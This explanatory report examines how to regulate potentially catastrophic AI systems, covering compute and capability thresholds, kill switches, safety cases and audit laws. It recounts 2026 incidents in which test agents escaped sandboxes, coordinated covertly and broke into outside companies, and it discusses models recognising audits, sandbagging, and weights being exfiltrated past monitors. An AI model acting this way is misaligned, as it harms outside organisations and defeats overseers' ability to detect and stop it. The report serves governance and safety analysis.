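# Regulating the most dangerous AI systems: real-time monitoring, mandatory shutdown mechanisms and limits on research

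## What are these measures, and why are they being proposed?

Most law on artificial intelligence (AI) deals with harms that a court or a regulator can put right afterwards, such as a biased hiring tool or a leaked database. A smaller set of proposals concerns existential risk, the possibility that an AI system causes human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's control over its future. Some lawmakers, researchers and campaigners want to put systems that might do this in the strictest tier of regulation, where the heaviest duties or an outright ban would apply. Four measures recur in their proposals: monitoring these systems in real time, requiring developers to be able to shut them down, requiring developers to prove beforehand that they have reduced the risk, and prohibiting some research.

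### How a model comes into being and runs

Each measure acts at a different point in the life of a model. Suppose a company wants to build a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. It fills a data centre with 30,000 specialised chips and runs them for 90 days. During this process, called training, the chips process a vast amount of text and other data, adjusting the model's internal numbers a little at a time until its outputs improve. If each chip completes about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run takes roughly 9 × 10^25 operations, a total known as the training compute. Regulators like to use this total because a company can calculate it before the run starts, and a law can attach duties to any run above a chosen figure, called a compute threshold.

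The training run produces a file of numbers called the model weights. A trillion of them at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Running the finished model, called inference, needs far less hardware than training it. One or two servers, with eight or sixteen chips in total, can hold a copy and answer many users at once, so the 30,000 chips could run roughly 1,900 to 3,750 copies at the same time. A thief with the file could run the model from a single rack almost anywhere. If the company released the weights for download, making it an open-weight model, anyone with enough chips could do the same. A government can find the training run because it needs a large building and a great deal of electricity, but the copies are much harder to find afterwards.

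Much of the present concern is about agents. An agent is a model that software runs in a loop. The model produces a command, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model produces the next command. In a chat, a person reads each answer before anything happens, but an agent can go on for hours without that check. In September 2026, after its agents had broken into outside systems, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, examined test runs that each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer from which commands are not supposed to reach the outside world.

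### The four measures

Real-time monitoring means continuously observing a model, a developer or a set of chips so that someone can step in while an event is still unfolding. In the example, the data centre's operator might report to a government that a 30,000-chip run has begun, or a second program might check each of the agent's commands before it takes effect. Developers already do some monitoring of the second kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a program that blocks an agent's attempt to break out of its test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The proposals would require such monitoring and let a regulator see the results.

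A shutdown mechanism, or kill switch, is the technical and organisational means of stopping a model's inference and cutting off access to it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain one. When every copy of a model runs in the developer's own data centres, the hard questions are who orders the shutdown and how fast it takes effect. A central switch cannot stop copies run from weights held elsewhere.

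Requiring proof of risk reduction puts the burden on the developer. This proof usually takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The company in the example would have to persuade a regulator before the 90 days began, before release, or both. If it failed, the chips would stay idle or the model would not be released.

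Limits on research go furthest because they aim to prevent a system from being built. A cap on training compute would forbid the example training run. Other proposals would restrict research by its goal. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, for instance, would outlaw AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a broad range of domains or tasks, although "superintelligence" more often means AI that exceeds human ability across most domains. Limits could also cover automated AI research, in which AI systems work on improving AI.

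### "Taking control": the package in 2023

These measures predate the current bills. In October 2023, shortly before the UK hosted an international summit on AI safety, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) combined all four in one plan. Andrea Miotti worked for the campaign group Control AI and the AI company Conjecture. The plan centres on an international body, the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) Only MAGIC could train models above a "moratorium threshold" of 10^24 operations, around the scale of ChatGPT at the time. The 30,000-chip cluster would pass that total in about 23 hours. Miotti also proposes a lower "danger threshold" but gives no figure for it. A company could train a model between the two thresholds only if it had affirmative evidence of safety that satisfied a regulator. Nothing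 would change for models below both thresholds. MAGIC would have to revise the thresholds over time, because better methods keep getting more capability from the same compute.

The kill switch in this plan is an emergency procedure rather than a button. Government staff watch frontier development for signs of danger, raise an alarm when the risk passes a set level, and then contact the developer or its computing supplier, which halts the training run or withdraws access to the model. Miotti wanted governments to rehearse this every few months. One suggested drill was to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

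The demand for proof of safety was a reaction to companies' "responsible scaling policies", under which a developer voluntarily tests its models for dangerous abilities and undertakes to respond if it finds them. Miotti objected that such policies presume a model safe until a test shows otherwise, and that they let a company set its own rules aside if it thinks a competitor is more dangerous. However, the paper concedes that AI experts did not know how to show that a system is safe, so requiring proof would amount to a ban until they did. Its criteria are only illustrations, such as evidence that defeating a model's safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000.

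Under Miotti's timetable, one major country would adopt a compute cap first, and most of the major AI powers would sign a treaty within a year of the summit, but no such treaty followed.

### The argument for a strictest tier

Behind the plan, and behind the later bills, lie three claims. Critics dispute all of them.

Some AI systems may do irreversible harm. The fear is that a system will pursue an aim its developers did not intend, run as thousands of copies, and be competent enough to evade the people trying to stop it. Much of the support for this concern comes from people who build such systems. Miotti cites a 2023 statement, whose signatories included the heads of the three leading AI companies, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at around 10 to 25 percent.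 In a 2026 letter to AI companies, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office quoted a newer warning from the companies' own top scientists of a "real risk" that capabilities accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems.

Sceptics call this speculation because no AI system has come near such an outcome, there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency, and a figure like 10 to 25 percent is one person's judgement, however well informed. On this view, a government that bases a licensing regime on such numbers imposes definite burdens for an imagined benefit and neglects harms that are already happening. The sceptics are right about the numbers, and the case for a strictest tier should not rely on them. But the absence of past cases is also weak evidence, because extinction can happen only once. Two more modest questions do have answers: whether today's systems act outside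 their instructions, and whether their developers notice when they do.

Liability after the event cannot repair harm of this kind. Liability law makes whoever causes an injury compensate the victim, and the prospect of paying makes companies careful. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Even a much smaller catastrophe could cause more damage than the developer could pay for. A firm worth $1 trillion stands to lose the same amount whether it causes $1 trillion of damage or $50 trillion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to prevent the additional damage. Defenders of liability reply that the faults behind large accidents usually cause small ones too. If companies have to pay for the small accidents, they will fix those faults, which they understand better than any regulator does. This argument holds when the small accidents are discovered and share a cause with the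 large ones.

Developers in competition may also spend too little on safety. A company that delays a model for more testing bears all the losses from the delay, while everyone, including its rivals, benefits from the lower risk. Anthropic came close to conceding this in August 2026, when it wrote of "race-to-the-bottom dynamics" and asked for a lawful, verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down together. It also admitted that by the spring it had been producing training exercises faster than its systems could vet them. When it froze changes for about a month to catch up, it flagged more than 10 percent of the exercises in use as faulty.

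Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, instead wants companies to move as fast as they can and to pause voluntarily if a product looks unsafe, according to TechRadar's *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI 'capture-the-flag' testing*. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that companies may do only what the law requires and stop "competing on safety". He adds that American law does not bind Chinese developers, so a national rule would not stop them. This last point is the most serious of the three, and it applies to every measure that a single country might adopt. Competing on safety works only if customers can tell which developer is safer, and the events of 2026 began in internal tests that no customer sees.

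### The incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, four AI companies disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers.

OpenAI's case was the most serious. The company was testing how well several of its models could attack software, and had switched off safeguards that its public products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents had found ways during May to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another, neither of which the set-up allowed. An internal team saw signs of this in late May, but the people who dealt with an outage that the agents caused on July 4 never learned how significant those signs were, and the tests resumed. From July 10, agents looking for the answers to the test used previously unknown software flaws and login details they had found online to enter the servers of Hugging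 Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19, and the company made its own announcement on July 21. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Most agents already had an answer that would have passed, but they kept going because they had read online about a stricter marking scheme, which OpenAI's version of the test did not use. Some agents saw what the others were doing and declined to join in.

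OpenAI (2026) at first described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal. By late August it was calling the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that today's models make loss of control a real possibility, meaning that a system pursues unintended aims and nobody can promptly stop it. OpenAI had not been running its current monitoring system on these tests, but concluded that the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company made that estimate itself, in hindsight, after tuning its monitors on the same incident. It also paused part of the training of its latest models and kept its largest planned run on hold, at what it described as significant cost. Huang could fairly cite this as an example of a company pacing itself, though OpenAI did so only after the harm.

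After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, which it described on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It later found a fourth, from January. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing contractor, Irregular. The models attacked real organisations while working on fictional hacking exercises, and one published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems.

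In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developer intends), because the models had apparently mistaken the internet for a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have relied on what the models wrote to make such strong claims about what they believed. It now attributed the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue the task. When its researchers re-ran the worst case with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still found no aim beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt at concealment.

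Meta's and Google's incidents came from the same fault at Irregular. On August 5, Meta said that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's service and blamed the contractor's misconfiguration, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Irregular notified the affected developers in late July, but Google publicly confirmed the incidents only in September, when the Wall Street Journal broke the story, according to Business Standard's *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Gemini had stopped each time, and Google concluded that the model had not acted against its training. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google said it had stayed silent because its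 safety checks had worked as intended.

Thierer wrote in Reason that the system in the OpenAI breach "was directed to do something, and then did it". That description fits the Irregular cases better, because Irregular's tests left a way through open, whereas OpenAI's agents forced their way through. Still, no company found a system pursuing its own goals, and nothing that happened was close to irreversible. The incidents are thin evidence for the claim about extinction.

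These incidents are more informative about whether developers notice problems. The developers could stop their models, but for days or months they did not know that they needed to. OpenAI raised an alarm nine days after the first use of Hugging Face logins and began stopping the runs that same day. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and the two victims the company had managed to contact by the end of July had detected nothing themselves. Victims who do not know of an injury cannot sue over it, which weakens the case for relying on liability.

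Legislators used the incidents to press proposals they had already drafted. Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) noted that the text of the AI Kill Switch Act is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face's announcement. Its sponsors, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, cited the breach when they presented the bill on July 23. A Senate draft from March, published by Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (2026), already quoted an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training and a later appeal to prohibit superintelligence. When Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed their superintelligence ban in September, MeriTalk reported that Sanders's office gave the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta incidents as the reason. That month, Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed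 him. President Trump had rejected limits the week before, more worried about losing the American lead over China.

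## How would a regulator decide which systems belong in the strictest tier?

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) puts safety and reporting duties on developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The law might have been expected to cover OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, but Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) that it did not. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, blames reliance on that compute threshold, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

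A regulator could go by something other than compute, but every basis for the line produces its own mistakes.

| Basis of the line | When a regulator can know it | What it wrongly includes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Large runs that yield weak models | Efficient models |
| Training cost | Roughly before training | Expensive failures | Strong models that cheap chips produced |
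| Tested capability | During and after training | Models that do well in tests but little harm in use | Abilities that the tests fail to bring out |
| Expected harm | As a forecast, revised after release | Systems whose risk the assessor overestimates | Harms with no usable probability |
| Autonomy, generality and intelligence | Mostly after training | Ordinary commercial agents | Narrow but dangerous tools |
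| The developer as a whole | Every year, from its accounts | A large firm's harmless models | Small firms, and people running downloaded weights |

### Training compute

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk" and adds duties such as testing and incident reporting. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set theirs at 10^26. The company with 30,000 chips would cross the European threshold on the tenth day of its 90-day run and finish just short of the American one, which it would cross with another week of training.

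The state laws in California, New York and Illinois cover transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A strictest tier would use a similar numerical threshold to decide which systems need a licence or are banned, so setting it too high or too low would do more harm.

The 10^26 figure has no scientific basis. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, trace it to SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill's supporters wanted a rough way to single out the generation of models after GPT-4, and no research finding suggests that models above the threshold are especially likely to cause a catastrophe. The law often uses rough proxies, as the paper acknowledges, so this one should be judged by how well it tracks danger.

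No other property of a model is available as early and as precisely as its compute. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, a memo from an expert meeting in Oxford, note that developers can predict a model's general ability reasonably well from its compute, data and design, though less well for specialised models and for those that reason at length before answering. A regulator can use such a forecast to require protection against theft before the model's weights exist.

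Critics reply that an early measurement is of little use if it measures the wrong thing. Training now has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned a high score. Compute thresholds date from a time when pretraining took about 99 percent of training computation and largely determined what a model could do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which had learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. O1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations. Both models also do better when given more computation during use, which training thresholds don't count. New models also don't always need more pretraining than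 their predecessors. GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, which cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI.

The most damaging evidence against a compute threshold came on December 4, 2026, when McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations, and in some cases far fewer. The total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote the same day that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26, even if it put no limit on the pace of its own research, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of his article. Kaplan still regards compute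 as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because running experiments and producing training data use so much of it. A threshold on the size of one run does not count that use.

But "most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Anthropic's largest models did exceed the 10^26 threshold and that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations. If he is right, the threshold still includes the strongest models, which are the ones a strictest tier is for. It does not define the frontier, though, and it may soon exclude even the strongest models.

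### How quickly a compute threshold wears out

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. If that rate holds, a capability that first took 10^26 operations would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years, which is below even the European threshold.

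Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the American threshold for large developers to 10^25. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because he believes its training is more efficient. But with training efficiency improving sixfold a year, a threshold ten times lower would miss as much as the old one did after only about 15 months.

The sixfold figure could be wrong in either direction. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, one technique makes training 4 times as efficient at 10^25 operations but only 1.1 times at 10^20. A developer far below the frontier would then gain less than the sixfold figure implies, and the threshold would last longer. The estimate also depends on benchmark scores.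 Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single capability index, warns that developers can optimise for particular tests and make their models look better than they are.

Progress may also be speeding up. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR, an independent evaluator, found capabilities at Anthropic advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR measured capability, not efficiency, but if efficiency gains also doubled their pace, the 15 months would shrink to less than eight.

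A regulator could keep lowering the compute threshold, but that would cover more developers. Renting the chips for a run of 10^25 operations costs around $14 million, which many companies far from the frontier can afford. A reporting duty might be tolerable for them, but a licence requirement or a ban would be hard to justify.

Counting the operations is also difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the compute used to generate artificial training data, or the part of a run that crashed and had to start again. If the law counted operations spent on artificial data, another 10^25 of them would take the company in the 30,000-chip example from just below the Californian line to just above it. A model above the threshold might also help to discover a better design, which the developer then uses to train a second model with less compute. Deciding how the law should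 treat that case is even harder. Lawmakers could answer each of these questions, but states might answer them differently, and developers would have a reason to plan their runs around the answers.

### Training cost

One of these problems is that as computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models pass any fixed number of operations. SB 1047 addressed this with a second condition, that the training compute must have cost at least $100 million. The AI Kill Switch Act also uses cost and revenue thresholds.

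A regulator can convert compute into cost. If a chip can do 10^15 operations a second and uses 40 percent of that capacity for useful work, it does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, 10^26 operations take 2.5 × 10^11 seconds of chip time, or about 69 million chip-hours, which cost about $139 million at $2 an hour.

Newer chips change the result. Nvidia's B200 can do about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and twice as many with less precise 8-bit numbers. Rental prices vary with the contract, and the $4 price used here is an assumption.

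| Chip | Useful operations a second | Chip-hours for 10^26 operations | Rent per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4 × 10^14 | 69 million | $2 | $139 million |
| B200, 16-bit | 9 × 10^14 | 31 million | $4 | $123 million |
| B200, 8-bit | 1.8 × 10^15 | 15 million | $4 | $62 million |

The same number of operations can therefore fall on either side of a $100 million threshold, depending on the number format. At $6 an hour, the 8-bit run would cost $93 million, which is still below the threshold. The gap is about to widen because Nvidia's Rubin chips, according to Nesov, run 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit.

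A cost threshold keeps small companies out, and a regulator can estimate the cost before training starts. But the cost depends on the price of chips, which has nothing to do with danger. When chips become cheaper, a developer can build the same model for less and fall below the threshold. A company that owns its chips pays no rent, so the law has to set a notional price. If a model must meet both a cost threshold and a compute threshold, as in SB 1047, the cost condition can only remove models from the tier, so it can't catch the efficient models that the compute threshold misses.

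### Tested capability

A regulator could instead test what a model can do, which measures the danger much more directly than a count of operations does. Developers already run such tests voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, describes one for biological weapons. Novices attempt a simulated version of the main steps, some with the model's help and some without, and the testers measure how much the model raises the success rate.

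But the developer has to build at least part of the model before anyone can test it. Testing at intervals during training helps, although a half-trained model is an imperfect guide to the finished one. If the strictest tier bans a system outright, a test at the end of training comes too late, because the weights already exist. Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that if discovering a dangerous ability brings heavy regulation, a developer has a reason not to look for it.

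OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare pretraining loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects improvements in method, and a developer knows it before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes loss as a research tool but objects to basing a limit on it. OpenAI's o1 had the same loss as the older GPT-4o, 0.904, yet scored 142.5 against 127 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, according to 机器之心. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the later o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

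Kaplan also points out that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers do not pay for low loss. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss scores from different developers are hard to compare anyway, because they depend on the data and on how each company divides text into units.

Tests of finished models are uncertain too. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time the task would take a skilled person. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours. A regulator with a 40-hour threshold could not have told whether the model was above or below it. Older tests no longer distinguish between models. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025, and errors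 in the questions make a score much above 93 percent nearly impossible. Developers justify releasing a model partly by showing that its abilities stay below some level, as *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues, and they cannot show this with the available tests if the model passes all of them.

Tests are better at showing that a model can do a dangerous task than at showing that it can't. A model may fail because the testers gave it poor instructions or too little time, and someone may later build software around it that supplies what was missing. Caputo and colleagues therefore treat test results as lower bounds on what a model can do.

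The problem is worse when a model detects signs of a test, because it might then behave better than it would in ordinary use or do a task badly on purpose. Anthropic uses automated audits to score how often its models misbehave, and lower scores are better. In Kaplan's figures for four recent models, the score fell as the underlying model grew, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. Kaplan reads this as early evidence that stronger pretraining makes models easier to align. But he acknowledges that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being evaluated. Part of its good score may therefore come from recognising the audit. A regulator who assigned tiers by that score alone would put the most capable of the four models in the lowest tier.

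Good results are usually less reliable than bad ones, so a rule should let a bad result alone move a system into a stricter tier but require more than a good result to move it out.

### Expected harm

A model's abilities are only part of the risk it creates. Skill at finding software flaws, for example, does more damage when many capable criminals can use it and few organisations have updated their systems. Caputo and colleagues would therefore define tiers by expected harm, which combines how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be. In their illustration, a 1 percent chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5 percent chance unacceptable. Developers would assess a system before pretraining, at points during training, after training and after release. A new criminal group or a new way round the safeguards could move an unchanged model into a higher tier.

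The memo also recommends safety buffers. If a measurement is imprecise, a system near a boundary goes into the higher tier, and the buffer is larger when the possible harm is more serious. Safeguards can move a system down a tier, but only if attackers cannot remove them. This condition matters for open-weight models because anyone can retrain them.

Measuring expected harm works best for cyberattacks, because security specialists have long experience of measuring them and small attacks will probably come before large ones and provide data. The method is least suited to existential risk. If a system has a one in a million chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths. At one in ten thousand, it is 800,000. No existing test can tell those two probabilities apart, yet they might put the system in different tiers. The memo accepts that loss of control is hard to quantify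 and suggests working from scenarios instead, with the top tier corresponding to a full disaster scenario and the lower tiers to parts of it. A regulator can use that approach, but it gives up the numerical comparison that was the main attraction of measuring expected harm. Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which the memo treats as a question for governments and the public rather than for companies.

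### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, supports a scheme that its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, set out in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Under the scheme, a system's tier depends on how many of three properties it has to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers would have no special duties for a system strong in none of these. Their duties would increase with each property, and they would need approval in advance to build a system strong in all three. The scheme would prohibit such a system if it also exceeded 10^27 operations in training, or 10^20 operations a second in use. The second figure corresponds to about 250,000 of the chips in the 30,000-chip example.

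This comes closest to describing what people fear about losing control of AI. A program that plays chess brilliantly is no threat, and a system that knows a great deal but acts only when a person asks is easier to contain than one that pursues a goal for days. The limit on computation in use also covers the computing power needed to run a system, which training thresholds ignore.

The weakness is the word "strong", because there is no agreed scale for autonomy, and much of a system's autonomy comes from the software that turns a model into an agent. Read loosely, the word would cover the coding agents that companies already sell in all three properties, bringing a large part of the industry into the tier, while a strict reading would leave the tier empty until a system surpassed people at almost everything, which may be too late. Counting strong properties also puts a narrow tool for designing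 viruses in a low tier, although it could do enormous harm. That omission is reasonable if the tier is concerned only with loss of control, but a tier meant to prevent extinction by any route would need a separate rule for such tools.

### The developer as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Financial regulation often works this way, because a bank's products change too quickly for a regulator to approve each one. Rules for companies could also cover more than the properties of a model, such as protection against sabotage by employees or the company's use of its unreleased systems.

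Such a spending threshold would have covered all four companies in the incidents of 2026, however much compute their models had used. It is also easy to administer, because accounts show how much a company spends and, according to the paper, only five to ten American firms are at the frontier. A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and banking regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one.

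The more serious objection, which the authors also raise, is that dangerous abilities may spread to smaller developers. Renting chips for a run of 10^26 operations costs roughly $60 million to $140 million on the figures above. A developer also pays for staff, data and failed experiments, but its total spending could still be well below $1 billion. If efficiency improves sixfold in a year, the same capability would then cost about $10 million to $23 million. An entity threshold also doesn't identify which of a large company's systems are dangerous. That is acceptable for a duty to report, but a duty to stop training has to apply to particular systems.

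For these reasons a regulator would do better to combine several criteria than to rely on one. It can use spending to decide which companies to supervise continuously, and then use tests to decide which of their systems move into the strictest tier. Kaplan likewise favours several measures, including capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating the developer's own research. A compute threshold is still useful as an early notice, particularly for companies the regulator has never heard of. If the owner of the 30,000 chips were a start-up, the regulator might learn nothing from its spending and would have no model to test, but a duty to report any planned run above 10^25 operations would alert the regulator before the run began.

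## What would developers have to prove before they could train or release such a system?

When the owner of the 30,000 chips reports its planned run, a regulator can ask for evidence that the resulting model will be safe. Before training there is no model to test, so the company can offer only forecasts, plans and proof that its network is secure. Better evidence becomes available as the model is developed. A law could require evidence before training, before internal deployment (the developer's own use of a model it has not released) or before release. Checking only at release would have come too late for Hugging Face, because the agents that broke in were part of an internal test.

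### From hazard to permission

The developer starts by listing harmful things the system might do, such as help someone make a biological weapon, attack software, or copy its own weights to a computer outside the company. Someone then has to decide how much risk of each is acceptable, and should do so before the tests. Otherwise, the developer can pick a level that its results already meet.

Tests show which hazards the model could cause. For each one, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers or limits on what an agent may do, and tests again while people try to defeat them. The developer also has to protect the weights from theft, preferably with security in place before training produces them, because safeguards added later would not apply to a stolen copy.

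The developer then sets out its argument in a safety case, outsiders look for errors in it, and the regulator decides whether to grant permission. The regulator should specify the setting that the permission covers, since evidence about 1,000 copies on a company's own network is of little use in judging a release to millions of customers. After release, the developer has to reopen the case when something important changes, such as users finding a way past the filters.

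### A safety case for one hazard

Suppose the company wants 1,000 copies of its finished model to write code on its own network for 90 days. The hazard is that a copy sends the weights to an outside computer, where the company could no longer switch the model off. The regulator will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of this over the 90 days. The figures are invented, but the structure is typical.

| Claim | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
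|---|---|---|
| The weights cannot leave within 90 days | A cap of 10 gigabytes a day on outgoing traffic, so a terabyte needs 100 days | The model compresses the file or finds another exit |
| The model is unlikely to try | Audits and past use suggest a chance of at most 1 in 100 | The model behaves better when it recognises an audit |
| A monitor would catch an attempt | Testers told the model to try 300 times, and the monitor caught every attempt | 300 attempts are too few |
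| Real attempts would be no harder to catch than the testers' | Testers rewarded the model for evading the monitor | The model held back, or nobody thought of the method it would use |

The claim about traffic is wrong, because a model that can compress the weights to half their size could send them out in only 50 days. The company could lower the cap to 2 gigabytes a day, so that even the compressed file would take 250 days.

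The monitor's perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks. When a test finds no failures in *n* independent attempts, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. After 300 attempts with no misses, the monitor might still miss 1 in 100. The company could multiply this by the 1 in 100 chance that the model tries at all and arrive at 1 in 10,000, the regulator's limit.

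That multiplication assumes the two chances are unrelated. But a capable model might try only after finding a way past the monitor. The monitor would then miss almost every real attempt, and the overall risk would be close to 1 in 100, a hundred times the limit. If the company made no assumption about what the model is inclined to do, the monitor alone would have to miss no more than 1 in 10,000 attempts. Showing that would take about 30,000 test attempts without a miss. Even those tests would not be fully independent, because every copy of the model has the same weights, so a trick that works for one copy works for all of them.

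The weakest step is the claim that real attempts would be no harder to catch than the testers' attempts. More tests of the same kind cannot fix this weakness, because researchers cannot learn from 30,000 tests whether the monitor would catch a method that none of them used. Researchers can make the claim more plausible, but not prove it, by training the model to try harder or having other teams attack the monitor.

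The incidents of 2026 exposed a more basic failure in the claim about exits, since the test environments were less closed than the developers believed. An outsider can check such a claim by trying to get out of the sandbox. A written safety case is worth having if only because it makes the company state an assumption that somebody else can test.

The example relies on controls. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes other arguments a developer could make, including that the model is unable to do the harm, or that it would not do it even though it could. Inability is the easiest to show, but that argument stops working as models improve. The argument that the model would not do the harm depends on audits, and a model may recognise that it is being audited.

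### Who has to prove what

Laws differ in what happens when the evidence is incomplete.

Under a disclosure law, a developer can train or release a model without anyone's approval. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, as Tam explains in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. The company chooses the content of its framework. The state can penalise it for breaking its own rules or misleading the public, but has to prove the violation.

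SB 53's reporting duty is also narrow. A loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. If the weights escaped without such deception, the company might have nothing to report until someone was hurt. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, dropped the requirement of actual harm but left out the deception category, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

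The EU AI Act goes further by requiring the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to test it, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show compliance. The European Commission can fine a developer and restrict or withdraw its model. But the developer needs no permission to start, so the Commission has to find problems and act on them. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) note in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that the regulatory system also depends on unfinished technical standards and on whether the institutions have enough capacity.

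Audit laws require someone other than the developer to examine the evidence. California's SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess models for safety and risk. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. In November, experts advising Governor Newsom recommended that the state set the baseline itself and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

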